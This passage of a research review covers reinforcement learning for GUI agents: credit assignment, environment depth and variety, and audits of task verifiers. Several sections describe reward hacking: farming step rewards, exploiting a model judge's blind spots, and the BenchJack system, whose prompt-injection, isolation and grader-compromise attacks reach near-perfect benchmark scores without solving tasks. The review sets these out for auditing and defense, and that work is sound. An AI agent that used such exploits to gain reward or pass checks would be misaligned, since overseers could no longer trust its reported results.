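ADMIRE came first in every row, but its lead over the outcome reward on AndroidWorld is only about five of 116 tasks for each model. The results by difficulty are even less reliable. Zheng and colleagues report that on hard tasks the outcome reward lowered the larger model's success rate from 14.3% to 9.5%, while ADMIRE raised it to 19.0%. Those percentages match three, two and four tasks out of 21.

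Updating the milestones seems to matter less than having them. With fixed milestones written by people, the larger model scored 41.4% on AndroidWorld and 63.0% on MobileMiniWob++, and the MobileMiniWob++ score is higher than ADMIRE's own. Removing the reward for progress in failed rollouts caused the largest drop of any change Zheng and colleagues tried.

ADMIRE matches milestones against a description of the action, not the resulting state of the app, so an agent that describes a click on the search button but misses it might still receive the reward. These tests don't measure this weakness.

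### Tracing credit through the verifier's conditions

Many verifiers already check several conditions before they return a single number. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses those conditions to decide which actions deserve credit.

In the booking task, the conditions might be the right listing, dates and number of guests. VICT first looks for the actions connected to each condition, such as the click that changed the guest count or the one that finalized the booking. It then works out which conditions affected the score by recalculating the verifier's result with some of them changed, which requires no new rollouts. In an above-average rollout, it looks for conditions whose failure would have lowered the score, and in a below-average rollout, for conditions whose repair would have raised it. It adds a limited correction to the ordinary group-relative advantage for the actions connected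 to those conditions. If VICT can't find a reliable connection, it makes no correction.

The connection does not prove that an action caused the result. If the agent misses the plus button and books for one guest, the missed click changes nothing, so VICT would have no link from it to the guest count. VICT would attribute the error to the click that confirmed the booking, which is reasonable but doesn't identify the original mistake.

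Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the text-based environments ALFWorld and WebShop, with three runs per variant. They also tested simpler rules that used the same conditions.

| How the trainer assigns credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| VICT with random links between actions and conditions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Credit only for actions that make a result final | 86.1% | 75.4% |
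| A direct reward for the verifier's conditions | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| Full VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

The random links are a good control because they use the same conditions but attach them to the wrong actions, and nearly all of the gain disappears. Li and colleagues also emphasise that rewarding the conditions directly does worse than VICT, but this simpler method still achieves about 70% of VICT's improvement over GRPO on both tests. A trainer who wants a simple method could therefore get most of the benefit by rewarding the conditions separately.

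Connecting VICT to a benchmark's verifier took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and using it added 12 to 17% to training time on ALFWorld and WebShop. This overhead is modest for one verifier, but CUA-Gym has a separate grading program for each of its 32,112 tasks. VICT also requires information about which action changed which fact, and in a desktop program that may be available only when the agent saves a file.

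### Stopping credit at the first mistake

*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on about 15,000 recordings of people or agents using phone apps, without running the apps during training. At each recorded screen, the model proposes eight actions. The trainer joins the first proposal at each screen into one artificial rollout, the second into another, and so on. It then cuts each rollout at the first action that differs too much from the recorded one. Actions before that point earn positive rewards, and the wrong action earns a penalty. The trainer adjusts the rewards so that their total reflects how accurate the rollout was, how far it got and whether it finished.

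A comparison run used GRPO with one sparse reward per rollout and otherwise the same settings as SOLAR-RL. Its average reward collapsed after about 600 updates, while SOLAR-RL's kept rising. On recorded tasks of at least 14 steps with only a general instruction, GRPO levelled off at about 58 to 60% accuracy and SOLAR-RL peaked at about 66%. For tasks of 6 to 13 steps, the gap was only three or four percentage points. This fits the theory that a single reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

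The result in running apps is less impressive. The SOLAR-RL model scored 33.7% on AndroidWorld, and Zheng and colleagues measured its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 32.8%. The gap amounts to one task, and the test settings may differ. This may be partly because the next recorded screen always follows from the correct action, so the agent never sees the results of its own mistakes. The method can also penalise a valid alternative, such as typing a date instead of clicking it on a calendar as in the recording.

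Detailed feedback can take the form of hints instead of a reward. In *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a stronger model, Kimi K3, write a hint for every step of the agent's own rollouts. They then train the agent to act without the hints as it would with them. An 8-billion-parameter model's AndroidWorld score rose from 40.5% to 67.2%. When the hints covered the whole rollout instead of single steps, it reached only 51.7%.

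Their GRPO baseline rewarded the agent for matching Kimi K3's actions. It reached 52.6% on AndroidWorld but fell from 17.9% to 14.5% on MobileWorld, which has longer tasks across several apps. The drop suggests that rewarding an agent for copying another model's actions can hurt performance even when that model is much stronger. It isn't evidence against outcome rewards, because the baseline didn't use them.

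### The Echoverse run

Pandya and colleagues combined a database check at the end with a model's judgement of every step. They started from the model they trained by imitation and used five of their mock applications: banking, code hosting, forums, lodging and music streaming.

The outcome reward comes from the verifier described earlier. For the step reward, GPT-4.1 scores each action 1 or 0 from the screenshots. An action scores 1 if it changed the page's state or address and the next action builds on that change. Repeated clicks, errors, loops, aimless scrolling and stopping before the task is done score 0.

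The trainer adds the final outcome reward to the step reward of every action in the rollout. It then pools all actions from the eight rollouts of a task and subtracts their average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose half the rollouts succeed, all have the same length, and 70% of actions in each are productive. The average is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, which gives these advantages:

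| | Productive action | Unproductive action |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rollout | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Failed rollout | −0.2 | −1.2 |

A single productive click therefore counts as much as the success of the whole task. This corrects one fault of outcome rewards, since training now makes wasted clicks less likely even when they occur in successful rollouts. But it also gives the agent an incentive to make clicks that look productive even if they are not.

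Pandya and colleagues added safeguards against farming the step reward. If the final result is wrong, the last action gets no step reward, and the agent loses a further 0.1 if it declared the task finished. The agent therefore can't gain reward by guessing when to stop. They instructed the judge to compare consecutive screenshots and ignore the agent's own account of what it did. The held-out score uses only the outcome reward, so step rewards can't inflate it, but this doesn't prevent farming during training. The agent might still earn two step rewards by applying an unnecessary filter and then removing it, if the judge thinks that each action builds on the last.

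Pandya and colleagues kept tasks that were solved in one to three of four attempts and capped the number from the largest application, which left 353 tasks. They duplicated some tasks from the two smallest groups for balance. Training ran on 32 GPUs for a little over two passes through the tasks. They measured the rise from 58.8% to 68.0% on 125 held-out tasks, 25 from each application.

That is a gain of roughly 11 or 12 tasks in a single run. With 125 tasks, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Pandya and colleagues report no run with the outcome reward alone, so the database check, the choice of tasks or the additional practice could have produced some or all of the gain. The experiment shows that the combined reward can improve an agent beyond imitation, but not that the step reward helped. The held-out tasks come from the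 same five applications, so they don't test whether the agent can use unfamiliar software.

### When a model decides whether the task succeeded

Yang and colleagues' system, ZeroGUI, also uses a model to judge the final outcome. A language model invents the tasks from screenshots, so there is no program to grade them. The judge sees every screenshot from the rollout but not the agent's written responses, in which the agent might claim a success that never happened. It judges each rollout several times, and the trainer gives a reward if most of the verdicts are positive, or all of them in a stricter version.

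In experiments by Yang and colleagues, false positives did more damage than false negatives. They reason that a positive reward identifies actions to repeat, which is more specific guidance than a missing reward gives. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the two errors are equally harmful at equal rates, but only if they are random. A judge's false positives may not be random.

Voting can reduce random errors. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and the agent succeeds in 20% of attempts. With one verdict, only 53% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If three independent verdicts must all accept an attempt, this rises to 96%, but 27% of real successes are rejected. In practice, the verdicts come from the same model looking at the same screenshots. If the guest count never appears on the screen, all three can make the same mistake, and voting does little to stop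 an agent from learning to exploit that mistake.

Training with these rewards improved the OSWorld scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 14% and 63% relative to their original scores. The second stage of training also used the benchmark's own test tasks, with rewards from the judge, so the gains partly reflect practice on the test.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to comparing a program's rewards with a model's on the same tasks. Its outcome reward follows the benchmark's check of the result, while process rewards usually come from a model's judgement. On AndroidWorld, the larger model completed about four more tasks with the outcome reward than with process rewards, and the smaller model completed one fewer. On MobileMiniWob++, the larger model did worse with the outcome reward and the smaller did better. These mixed results don't favour either source, and the comparison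 changes the timing of the reward as well as its source. A cleaner test would train one copy of the agent on a program's final verdict and another on a model's, with everything else the same.

### Which results other groups have reproduced

The best-supported finding is that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards assigned by a program can improve an agent on the kind of tasks it practises. Lu et al., Lai et al. and Zheng et al. each found this with more than one starting model. Improvement on other tasks is less reliable. In two of these experiments, training with outcome rewards alone lowered scores outside the training set, on the 96 unpractised OSWorld tasks in one and on MobileMiniWob++ with the larger model in the other.

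Several groups have also found that finer-grained credit assignment beats plain GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, but each was testing its own method, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on the baseline. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.0% on WebShop for GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 66.1% in Li and colleagues' table. This may be partly because Huo and colleagues allow 30 steps per task and Li and colleagues only 15. VICT's lead would shrink from 17.5 points to 8.6 against the higher baseline.

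Feng and colleagues' method of comparing actions from the same state has the strongest record of these. It beats GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld and 7 on WebShop in Li and colleagues' table, and by 11 and 3 points in figures that Huo and colleagues reprint from another paper. Huo and colleagues' own method, which raises or lowers an action's credit according to the environment's text responses, improves on Feng's by less than two points on either test, too little to distinguish from the variation between runs on WebShop.

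There is less evidence from software with a real screen. One group has tested replay on OSWorld, and the main evidence for adaptive milestones on phones is a five-task lead on AndroidWorld. Entropulse has worked with three starting models, but only in experiments by its inventors. The value of Echoverse's step reward is untested, and a second run with that reward switched off would be enough to start measuring it.

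## Training experiments that vary the environment

Researchers can also change the software an agent practises on by making an application more complete, adding applications, allowing fewer steps, or concentrating on one awkward interface control. Many experiments that compare such changes use imitation learning, because a separate reinforcement learning run for every set of environments costs too much.

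### Shallow and deep practice for two websites

Pandya and colleagues call an environment *deep* if it supports every workflow that its tasks need and if each workflow leaves an effect in the stored data that a program can check. Its controls and error messages must also follow the real product's logic. A change must appear everywhere it should, so a cancelled meeting disappears from both people's calendars. Early choices must limit later ones, as when a guest's dates determine which rooms are free.

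They tested the value of depth on two live sites from WebVoyager, Allrecipes (a recipe site) and Hugging Face (where developers share AI models). For each site they built a shallow environment with short, self-contained tasks and a deep one with tasks whose steps depend on one another. They then trained one copy of their 9-billion-parameter model to imitate recordings from the shallow environments and another to imitate recordings from the deep ones.

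| Live site | Starting model | After shallow practice | After deep practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that shallow practice can be worse than none. The drop on Allrecipes is weak evidence for that, because they tested only a few dozen tasks per site, and with 40 tasks a five-point drop would be two tasks. The gain on Hugging Face, about six tasks out of 37, is more persuasive, though chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in eight. The two training sets were similar in size, but the researchers did not match them recording by recording.

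Deep practice also reduced the number of Hugging Face tasks on which the agent ran out of steps from 15 to 9. This drop is about as large as the gain in completed tasks, so much of the benefit may have come from the agent getting stuck in loops less often.

The experiment changed the tasks along with the software, so it is hard to tell what "depth" means in the result. A site with only short tasks would count as deep under the definition above if all of them worked. The comparison is therefore better evidence about practising long tasks with dependent steps than about building complete software.

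*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found a similar pattern in text environments. It compared how well agents trained by reinforcement learning in one environment performed in others. Agents performed better in other environments after training in ones that required long plans and showed a lot of information at each step, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Realism did not explain the differences, and ALFWorld, which has lifelike household chores, ranked last. The link between these features and transfer is only a correlation, and the environments differ in many other ways.

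### What training on CUA-Gym achieved

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of reinforcement learning in generated environments. They trained two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on 10,858 CUA-Gym tasks from more than 80 environments.

| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% |
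| WebArena | 35 billion parameters | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| WebArena | 397 billion parameters | 54.0% | 56.0% |

After training, the smaller model matched the untrained larger one on OSWorld-Verified. Reinforcement learning seems to account for all of its improvement there, because the model scored about 53% after the initial round of imitation, slightly less than before training.

Both tests include software that resembles the training environments. In OSWorld-Verified, this software includes the code editor VS Code as well as LibreOffice Calc, noted earlier. The smaller model also made some of its largest gains in VS Code. WebArena includes the code-hosting program GitLab, a forum like Reddit, and an online shop with an administration panel, while the 94 mock applications used in training include imitations of GitLab, Reddit and the shop-management systems Shopify and WooCommerce. Wang and colleagues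 describe WebArena as held out because its websites are separate from the mock applications. It therefore tests whether the agents can use new versions of familiar kinds of software.

The larger model gained more than the smaller one on OSWorld-Verified but less on WebArena. Its two-point gain on WebArena amounts to about 16 of 812 tasks and comes from a single training run. These results are good evidence that the training works on software similar to what the agent practised on, but much weaker evidence that it works on other software.

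### More rollouts, more tasks or more software

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes three ways to enlarge a training set: adding rollouts, adding tasks within the same software, and adding environments that follow different rules. It argues that general ability depends on adding environments.

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better with more tasks. They trained the same starting model separately on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 CUA-Gym tasks. The run with the largest set reached the highest OSWorld-Verified score and had not levelled off, while the two smaller runs stayed closer to the starting model's score. This is likely in part because the smaller runs repeated tasks more often. If each update uses 128 tasks, 100 updates go through the smallest set about nine times and the largest about once.

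Adding recordings without adding environments seems to help less on unfamiliar sites. Pandya and colleagues trained copies of their model on different-sized samples of their GPT-5.4 recordings, keeping each environment's share constant. Between 6,400 and 20,000 recordings, the average score on their own tests kept rising, though more slowly. On live sites, the WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. That fall is about nine tasks out of 300, so it shows a lack of improvement but not necessarily harm. The limit may apply only to imitation, where every additional recording comes from the same teacher.

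When Pandya and colleagues added environments instead, the average score on their own tests kept rising, and the WebVoyager score was highest with the full set. The WebVoyager result is better evidence, because the rise in the average was to be expected when the tests cover all twelve environments and each added environment gives the model practice for another part of them. In a separate experiment, they added their code-hosting environment to an earlier, smaller training mix, and the score on the live GitHub site rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which matches a rise from 24 to 26 tasks out of 41.

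Wang and colleagues separated environments from recordings more carefully. They trained the smaller model by imitation on three sets from CUA-Gym:

- 10 environments with 300 recordings each, or 3,000 in total
- 80 environments with about 38 recordings each, again 3,000 in total
- 80 environments with 75 recordings each, or 6,000 in total

Wang and colleagues found that going from 10 environments to 80, with the same total number of recordings, modestly improved performance on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the recordings across the 80 environments improved it substantially more. They nevertheless write that broader coverage brings gains that volume alone cannot recover. To support that claim, they would have needed to train on 6,000 recordings from 10 environments, which they did not do. Their results do show that adding environments and adding recordings both helped, and that adding recordings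 helped more over this range.

*WebGym* (2026) tested the effect of task variety by training an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on live websites, using a language model as judge. Removing half of the task subdomains lowered the peak score on unseen websites from 34.5% to 31.0%. According to *WebGym*, repetition of tasks cannot explain the gap, because training used only 36,000 rollouts and roughly 150,000 tasks remained.

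That argument doesn't account for how the trainer chose tasks. Hard tasks made up 30% of the practice but only about 3% of the collection. If they were still about 3% of the collection after the removal, about 4,800 hard tasks remained, and the trainer used each of them 2.2 times on average, compared with 1.2 times in the full collection. *WebGym* attributes a later decline in scores to repeated hard tasks, so repetition may explain part of the gap.

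In the comparison by Jin and colleagues described earlier, more variety did not help on OSWorld. Averaged over three runs, rather than counting tasks solved at least once, the model scored 46.8% when trained on generated programs, 48.1% when trained on OSWorld's own applications and 47.1% when trained on both. The mixed training set had twice as many recordings as either of the others, which had 3,715 each.

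Larger collections of environments exist for agents that call software functions directly instead of using a screen. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from zero to 1,978, and the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the gain came from the first 500 environments. A large part of the average gain came from a web search test, on which the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%.

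*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, with a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, but that comparison means little because the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten. A more useful result is that its 85 checked environments, with 2,575 tasks, produced a better score than rival systems with far more environments and tasks, so the number of environments a trainer needs evidently depends on their quality.

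### What a step limit teaches

An environment also limits how many steps the agent may take, and this can affect training as much as the choice of software. In *WebGym*, the original limits were 15, 30 and 45 steps for easy, medium and hard tasks. Reducing them to 10, 20 and 30 raised the peak score from 38.2% to 42.9%, a bigger gain than the 3.5 points from restoring the missing subdomains. Both scores are peaks on the test set, so they somewhat overstate performance.

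*WebGym* trains only on successful rollouts, so with a generous step limit the agent also learns from attempts in which it wandered for a long time before succeeding. A tighter limit turns those attempts into failures and removes them from training, along with some examples of recovery from late mistakes. Hard tasks in *WebGym* take about 12 steps on average, so a limit of 30 leaves ample room to complete them. The result offers little guidance for tasks that need hundreds of steps.

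Wang and colleagues trained models with a limit of 100 turns per rollout and allowed more than one action per turn. The models sent about one action per turn at the start of reinforcement learning, but this rose to between 1.4 and 1.9, which nobody had planned. Rollouts became 33 to 45% shorter with no loss of performance. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the turn limit, because rollouts that finish in time receive more reward than those that run out of turns.

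The agent combined actions selectively. In a sample of rollouts by the larger model, the most common combination was typing text and then pressing a key such as Enter. The agent issued right-clicks on their own 98% of the time, presumably because it has to see the menu before choosing from it.

### Practising a single control

Some failures come from a single control that the agent cannot operate reliably. An agent might find the right room but fail to pick the dates. Another lodging site would give it more practice with only one kind of calendar, so Echoverse includes the two single-control environments mentioned earlier, one for date pickers and one for search filters. The date pickers come in six types, and some tasks also require reasoning, such as choosing "10 business days after" a given date. The search filters range from price sliders to groups of checkboxes.

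The unfamiliar date pickers kept for testing include scrolling wheels, fiscal quarters and a calendar coloured like a heat map. The unfamiliar filters combine several controls in one panel, as on a property listings site. Pandya and colleagues trained separate copies of the model by imitation on date pickers, on filters, and on both.

| Test | Starting model | Trained on date pickers | Trained on filters | Trained on both |
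|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar date pickers | 60.0% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| Unfamiliar date pickers | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Familiar filters | 76.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Unfamiliar filters | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

Pandya and colleagues interpret the gains on unfamiliar controls as a sign that the models learned a rule and not a layout. The table also supports a less favorable interpretation, because training on date pickers improved performance on unfamiliar filters almost as much as training on filters did. On familiar controls, training on the same kind of control raised scores by more than training on the other kind did, by 9.5 points for date pickers and 6 points for filters. On unfamiliar controls, that advantage shrank to 3.3 and 2.0 points, or about five and three tasks. Most of what carried over to new designs was apparently more general skills,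 such as checking a form before submitting it or knowing when to stop.

Training on the two small single-control environments improved general skill with relatively little data. The model trained on both scored 34.3% on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, up from 29.5%, while the model trained on all twelve environments scored 37.2%. The two environments supplied only about 3,600 of the 21,009 recordings in the full training set.

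The larger set did not help with unfamiliar date pickers. The fully trained model scored 52.0% on them, while the model that practised only the two controls scored 57.3%. GPT-5.4, the teacher, scored 94.7% on the same test, so most of the gap between teacher and student remained after practice with 100 interfaces.

### Leaving features out

*How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (November 2026) trained agents in reduced applications, tested them in the full versions, and found that a sparse imitation of an application worked better for training than a fuller one. The study distinguishes *feature coverage* from *reward coverage*. Feature coverage is how many features the application has beyond those a task uses, so a booking site with no wish list has less of it. Reward coverage is how many of the successful ways to do the task the verifier accepts. It is lower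 if, for example, the verifier accepts dates chosen on the calendar but rejects typed ones.

Agents trained in applications with fewer extra features did better in the full applications. This is evidence against the worry that an agent trained in mock applications will fail when it meets unfamiliar menus. The gain came from tasks whose environments the researchers had not changed, so it was not a direct effect of simplification. Perhaps the agent succeeded more often on the simplified tasks and applied what it learned there to the others.

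The result is consistent with Pandya and colleagues, whose definition of depth also lets builders omit anything no task needs. Removing unused features would not break a control a task relies on.

*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) takes pruning further by generating a small application for each task, with only the logic that the task requires. A list of choices may contain as few as three to five wrong options. Scores rose steadily as the number of training applications grew from 240 to 969. The tests used 149 applications generated in the same way, so the rise shows that the agent got better at this kind of application. However, the Echoverse results show that such scores can keep rising while performance on live sites does not improve.

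Generated sites can be better practice for agents than copies of real ones. *Weblica* (2026) trained agents with reinforcement learning on saved copies of real websites and on generated sites. Training that included generated sites did better on most benchmarks than training on saved copies alone. A saved copy looks authentic but may respond to fewer of the agent's actions.

### Whether depth and variety compete

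The experiments seem to conflict. The comparison on two live sites supports building a few environments well, while the scaling experiments support building many. To reconcile these results, Pandya and colleagues propose a threshold of depth above which further environments add useful variety and below which they add noise.

The threshold fits the evidence, but nobody has measured it. The shallow-against-deep experiment did not vary the number of environments, and the scaling experiments did not vary depth. *WebHarbor* (2026) shows that combining depth and variety can work. It used reinforcement learning to train a model with about 4 billion parameters on 153 rebuilt websites, whose functions expand as new tasks require them. The model competes with leading open web agents on four benchmarks. Separating the effect of depth from that of variety would require a comparison with a shallow version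 of the same sites.

The two findings probably describe different ranges. An agent learns little about long work from a task whose steps don't depend on one another, and a hundred similar tasks may not change that. Once tasks have dependent steps and working controls, agents appear to learn things from new software that they don't learn from more recordings of the same software. If screen-based agents follow the *Agent-World* curve, returns would not flatten until around 500 environments, so CUA-Gym, with 110, and Echoverse, with 12, would both still have room to gain from variety.

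## Audits: testing environments for bugs and exploits

Adding environments helps only if they work. Once builders consider an environment finished, an audit is a search for faults that they missed when testing it during development.

A finished environment can have three kinds of faults: the task may be impossible, the verifier may reject good work (a false negative), or the verifier may accept bad work (a false positive). Trainers often can't identify the fault from the rewards alone. If eight attempts at a task all earn zero reward, the task may be impossible, the verifier may be rejecting good work, or the task may just be hard.

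The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts such faults into failures of *task validity* and failures of *outcome validity*. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task exactly when it has the skill being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader passes exactly the attempts that succeeded. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that manual inspection for the checklist found benchmarks that overestimated performance by up to 100%.

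### A testing sequence

Projects test their environments in different ways, but the steps they use fit into a sensible order, with cheap checks first.

| Step | A fault it could catch on the lodging site | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interface tests | The plus button changes the number on the screen but not in the database | A control that a test script can operate and an agent can't |
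| 2. Solvability check | Another guest already has the loft on 13 March | A verifier that rejects some correct bookings |
| 3. Do-nothing and wrong-answer attempts | The verifier passes an empty run or a booking for one guest | Mistakes that nobody thought to try |
| 4. Independent human solve | The instruction doesn't make clear which of two similar lofts it means | Trouble that only agents have |
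| 5. Trial rollouts, read by a person or a model | Agents keep leaving the guest counter at one | Flaws that agents rarely hit |
| 6. Adversarial search | An agent can reach the confirmation page without booking | Flaws that the searcher isn't clever enough to find |
| 7. Retest after repair | A new rule against extra bookings now rejects correct ones | Anything that the earlier steps would also miss |

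Interface tests and solvability checks come early because programs and coding agents can run them, and because they can catch faults, such as a broken booking button, before a person tries the task. The human solver should not have written the task and should work from the instruction alone, as two people do for every task in OSWorld 2.0.

People can still overlook faults that only affect agents. Pandya and colleagues note that a person might never notice a problem with the guest counter that caused agents to fail on their lodging site. Trial rollouts by agents expose such faults. A reviewer then has to decide whether the agent or the environment caused each failure. When the cause is unclear, Pandya and colleagues prefer to repair the environment, because withholding a task does less harm than training on one that teaches the agent the wrong behavior.

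Auditors also need to read the runs marked successful, both before and during training, because a false positive looks like a success in the logs. In small simulations, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the share of accepted answers rising steadily while the share of correct ones eventually falls, a decline that someone watching only the reward would have missed. The trained model was less likely to end up using a hack when the audit covered more of the possible hacks from the start.

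### Planting mistakes in correct runs

Wrong-answer attempts are most useful when the tester knows in advance what verdict each one should get. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prepared such attempts for benchmarks of coding, terminal work and customer service. Where a benchmark came with a script that solves the task, they ran the script in full, ran it partway, ran nothing, and corrupted one file in the finished result. The official verifier had to accept the full solution, and repeated runs had to agree.

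They also tested the attempts themselves by deleting a check from the verifier and seeing whether the verdict on any attempt changed. For example, if removing the guest-count check leaves the verdict on every prepared booking the same, the tester needs to add a booking with the wrong number of guests.

Zhang and colleagues used these attempts to grade verifiers that coding agents had written. The verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. This is only weak evidence that they resist cheating, because the wrong attempts were mostly incomplete or damaged work, and nobody had designed them to fool a verifier.

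*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applies a similar method to two benchmarks whose tasks researchers also use for reinforcement learning. WorkArena has browser tasks in ServiceNow, a business platform, and AppWorld simulates everyday apps that agents operate through function calls. Abrich edited correct runs by hand to leave out a step, change a value, or add an unrequested change. A separate check of the stored data then showed what each edited run had done.

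AppWorld's verifiers rejected all 168 runs with an omission or a wrong value. WorkArena's verifiers rejected 84 of 93 such runs, and in the other nine the omission was harmless because the field already had the right default value.

Verifiers often missed changes that the task hadn't requested. WorkArena's form verifier, called once after submission, passed all 36 valid runs that had filled in an extra field. A script on the page was supposed to detect extra fields, but its record can be lost when submitting the form loads a new page. Checking after every entry caught many of these changes, but the verifier still passed all eight runs in which the agent filled an extra text or reference field last. AppWorld accepted a duplicate payment request in all three versions of a task about splitting a dinner bill, and a duplicate song in all three versions of another task. A check that counted the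 new records rejected the six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs.

In 29 of the failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline results, a real agent made this mistake by issuing the same payment request twice. When a run with a duplicate earns the same reward as a correct run, the reward neither discourages nor encourages duplicates. The Echoverse verifier has a similar gap because it accepts extra changes by design. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the counts show where the verifiers miss errors but do not measure how often agents make them.

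### What people found in OSWorld

OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, companies and laboratories that used it reported about 300 more problems. A team of about ten people then spent roughly two months fixing them (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025).

Many of the repairs fixed false negatives, in which the verifier rejected acceptable work. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but an agent could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone. Another asked the agent to join two tables without saying what to do with the second header row. The designers had also labelled some tasks impossible because they hadn't thought of a solution. For example, an agent could change the background of the code editor VS Code by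 installing an extension, but the verifier would mark the task as failed.

Other tasks failed before the agent did anything. One setup script pressed the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else, and the instruction to paste a picture "where my cursor is" no longer referred to the place the verifier checked.

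XLANG Lab changed the verifier instead of the task wherever it could, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. It added more accepted solutions, allowed small differences in colour and formatting, and flagged tasks that depended on websites that could change. Loosening a check to accept more correct work can also let some incorrect work pass.

Epoch AI examined a post-repair version of the benchmark. One researcher inspected and classified every task except eight that require Google Drive, and a second reviewed a random sample. They judged that about 10% of the tasks still had errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate they consider normal for a benchmark.

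All three faults appear among their examples. One task is to find which films from the "IMDB Top 30 list" the user hasn't seen, but the researchers couldn't identify the list. A task about rental cars gives only the dates, but its verifier also requires pick-up and return at noon. Another requires the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet displayed at 260%, but its verifier accepts any lower figure, even an unreadable 10%. In at least one case the stored answer was wrong, so an agent could pass only by miscalculating.

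Epoch AI also found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, without the graphical interface, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with a short program. Verifiers are correct to pass these solutions, because the work gets done. But a trainer who wants an agent to practise clicking, perhaps for software that accepts no commands, could reward hundreds of rollouts that contain almost none. To avoid this, the trainer would have to block the command line or choose other tasks.

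The benchmark's maintainers also changed about another 10% of the instructions between the July 2025 revision and the inspection, so part of any rise in scores over that period could come from repaired tasks. About 10% of tasks relied on live web data, which can also change.

### Repairing Echoverse between training rounds

Pandya and colleagues continue to audit their environments during training. Their repair agents may change the application, the task or the verifier, but any repair that reduces what a task requires counts as a new fault. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise the pass rate would be to make the tasks easier.

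One repair often fixes many tasks, as it did with the guest counter and the chat application's verifier. On the forum site, agents had solved none of a set of 37 tasks. After the interface was repaired and pages loaded faster, they solved 36.

Pandya and colleagues then compared a model trained on the lodging site before repair with one trained after it. The first scored 16.2% and the second 38.5%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap to their teacher, GPT-5.4, at 50.4%. The tasks and the verifier changed along with the site, and each model was tested on the version it was trained on. Some of the gain may therefore come from the removal of test tasks that a broken control had spoiled, rather than from better training.

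Pandya and colleagues argue that the effect of the site alone can't be isolated, because a site that can't set a guest count can't offer tasks that require one. That is true of the training, but both models could have been given the same test on the repaired site, and the difference between their scores would have measured how much the better training helped.

### Searching for exploits on purpose

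Most of the faults described so far turn up when someone attempts the task as intended, but finding exploits requires trying to get the reward without doing the task. Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, automated this search in a system called BenchJack. A coding agent maps how a benchmark grades its tasks, scans the code for flaws, then builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The attack may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

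From past incidents, the researchers derived eight classes of flaw:

| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share a machine or a process, so the agent's changes can affect the grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text supplied by the agent as if it were program code |
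| Prompt injection | A model judge treats part of the agent's answer as instructions |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts any reply that contains the expected word |
| Evaluation logic gap | The grader checks for something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a file or report that the agent could have produced |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need, which make other flaws worse |

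BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Its attacks worked on all 369 OSWorld tasks and all 812 WebArena tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects. One flaw in shared grading code can be enough to compromise every task in a benchmark.

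The same group had reported a lower OSWorld score of 73% in April 2026, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). There seems to be no published explanation of the difference. Part of the later paper's attack used a single task to reach the grading machine, where it could change the scores of all the other tasks. An attack that had to fool each task's check separately would probably miss some, which may be why the April figure was lower.

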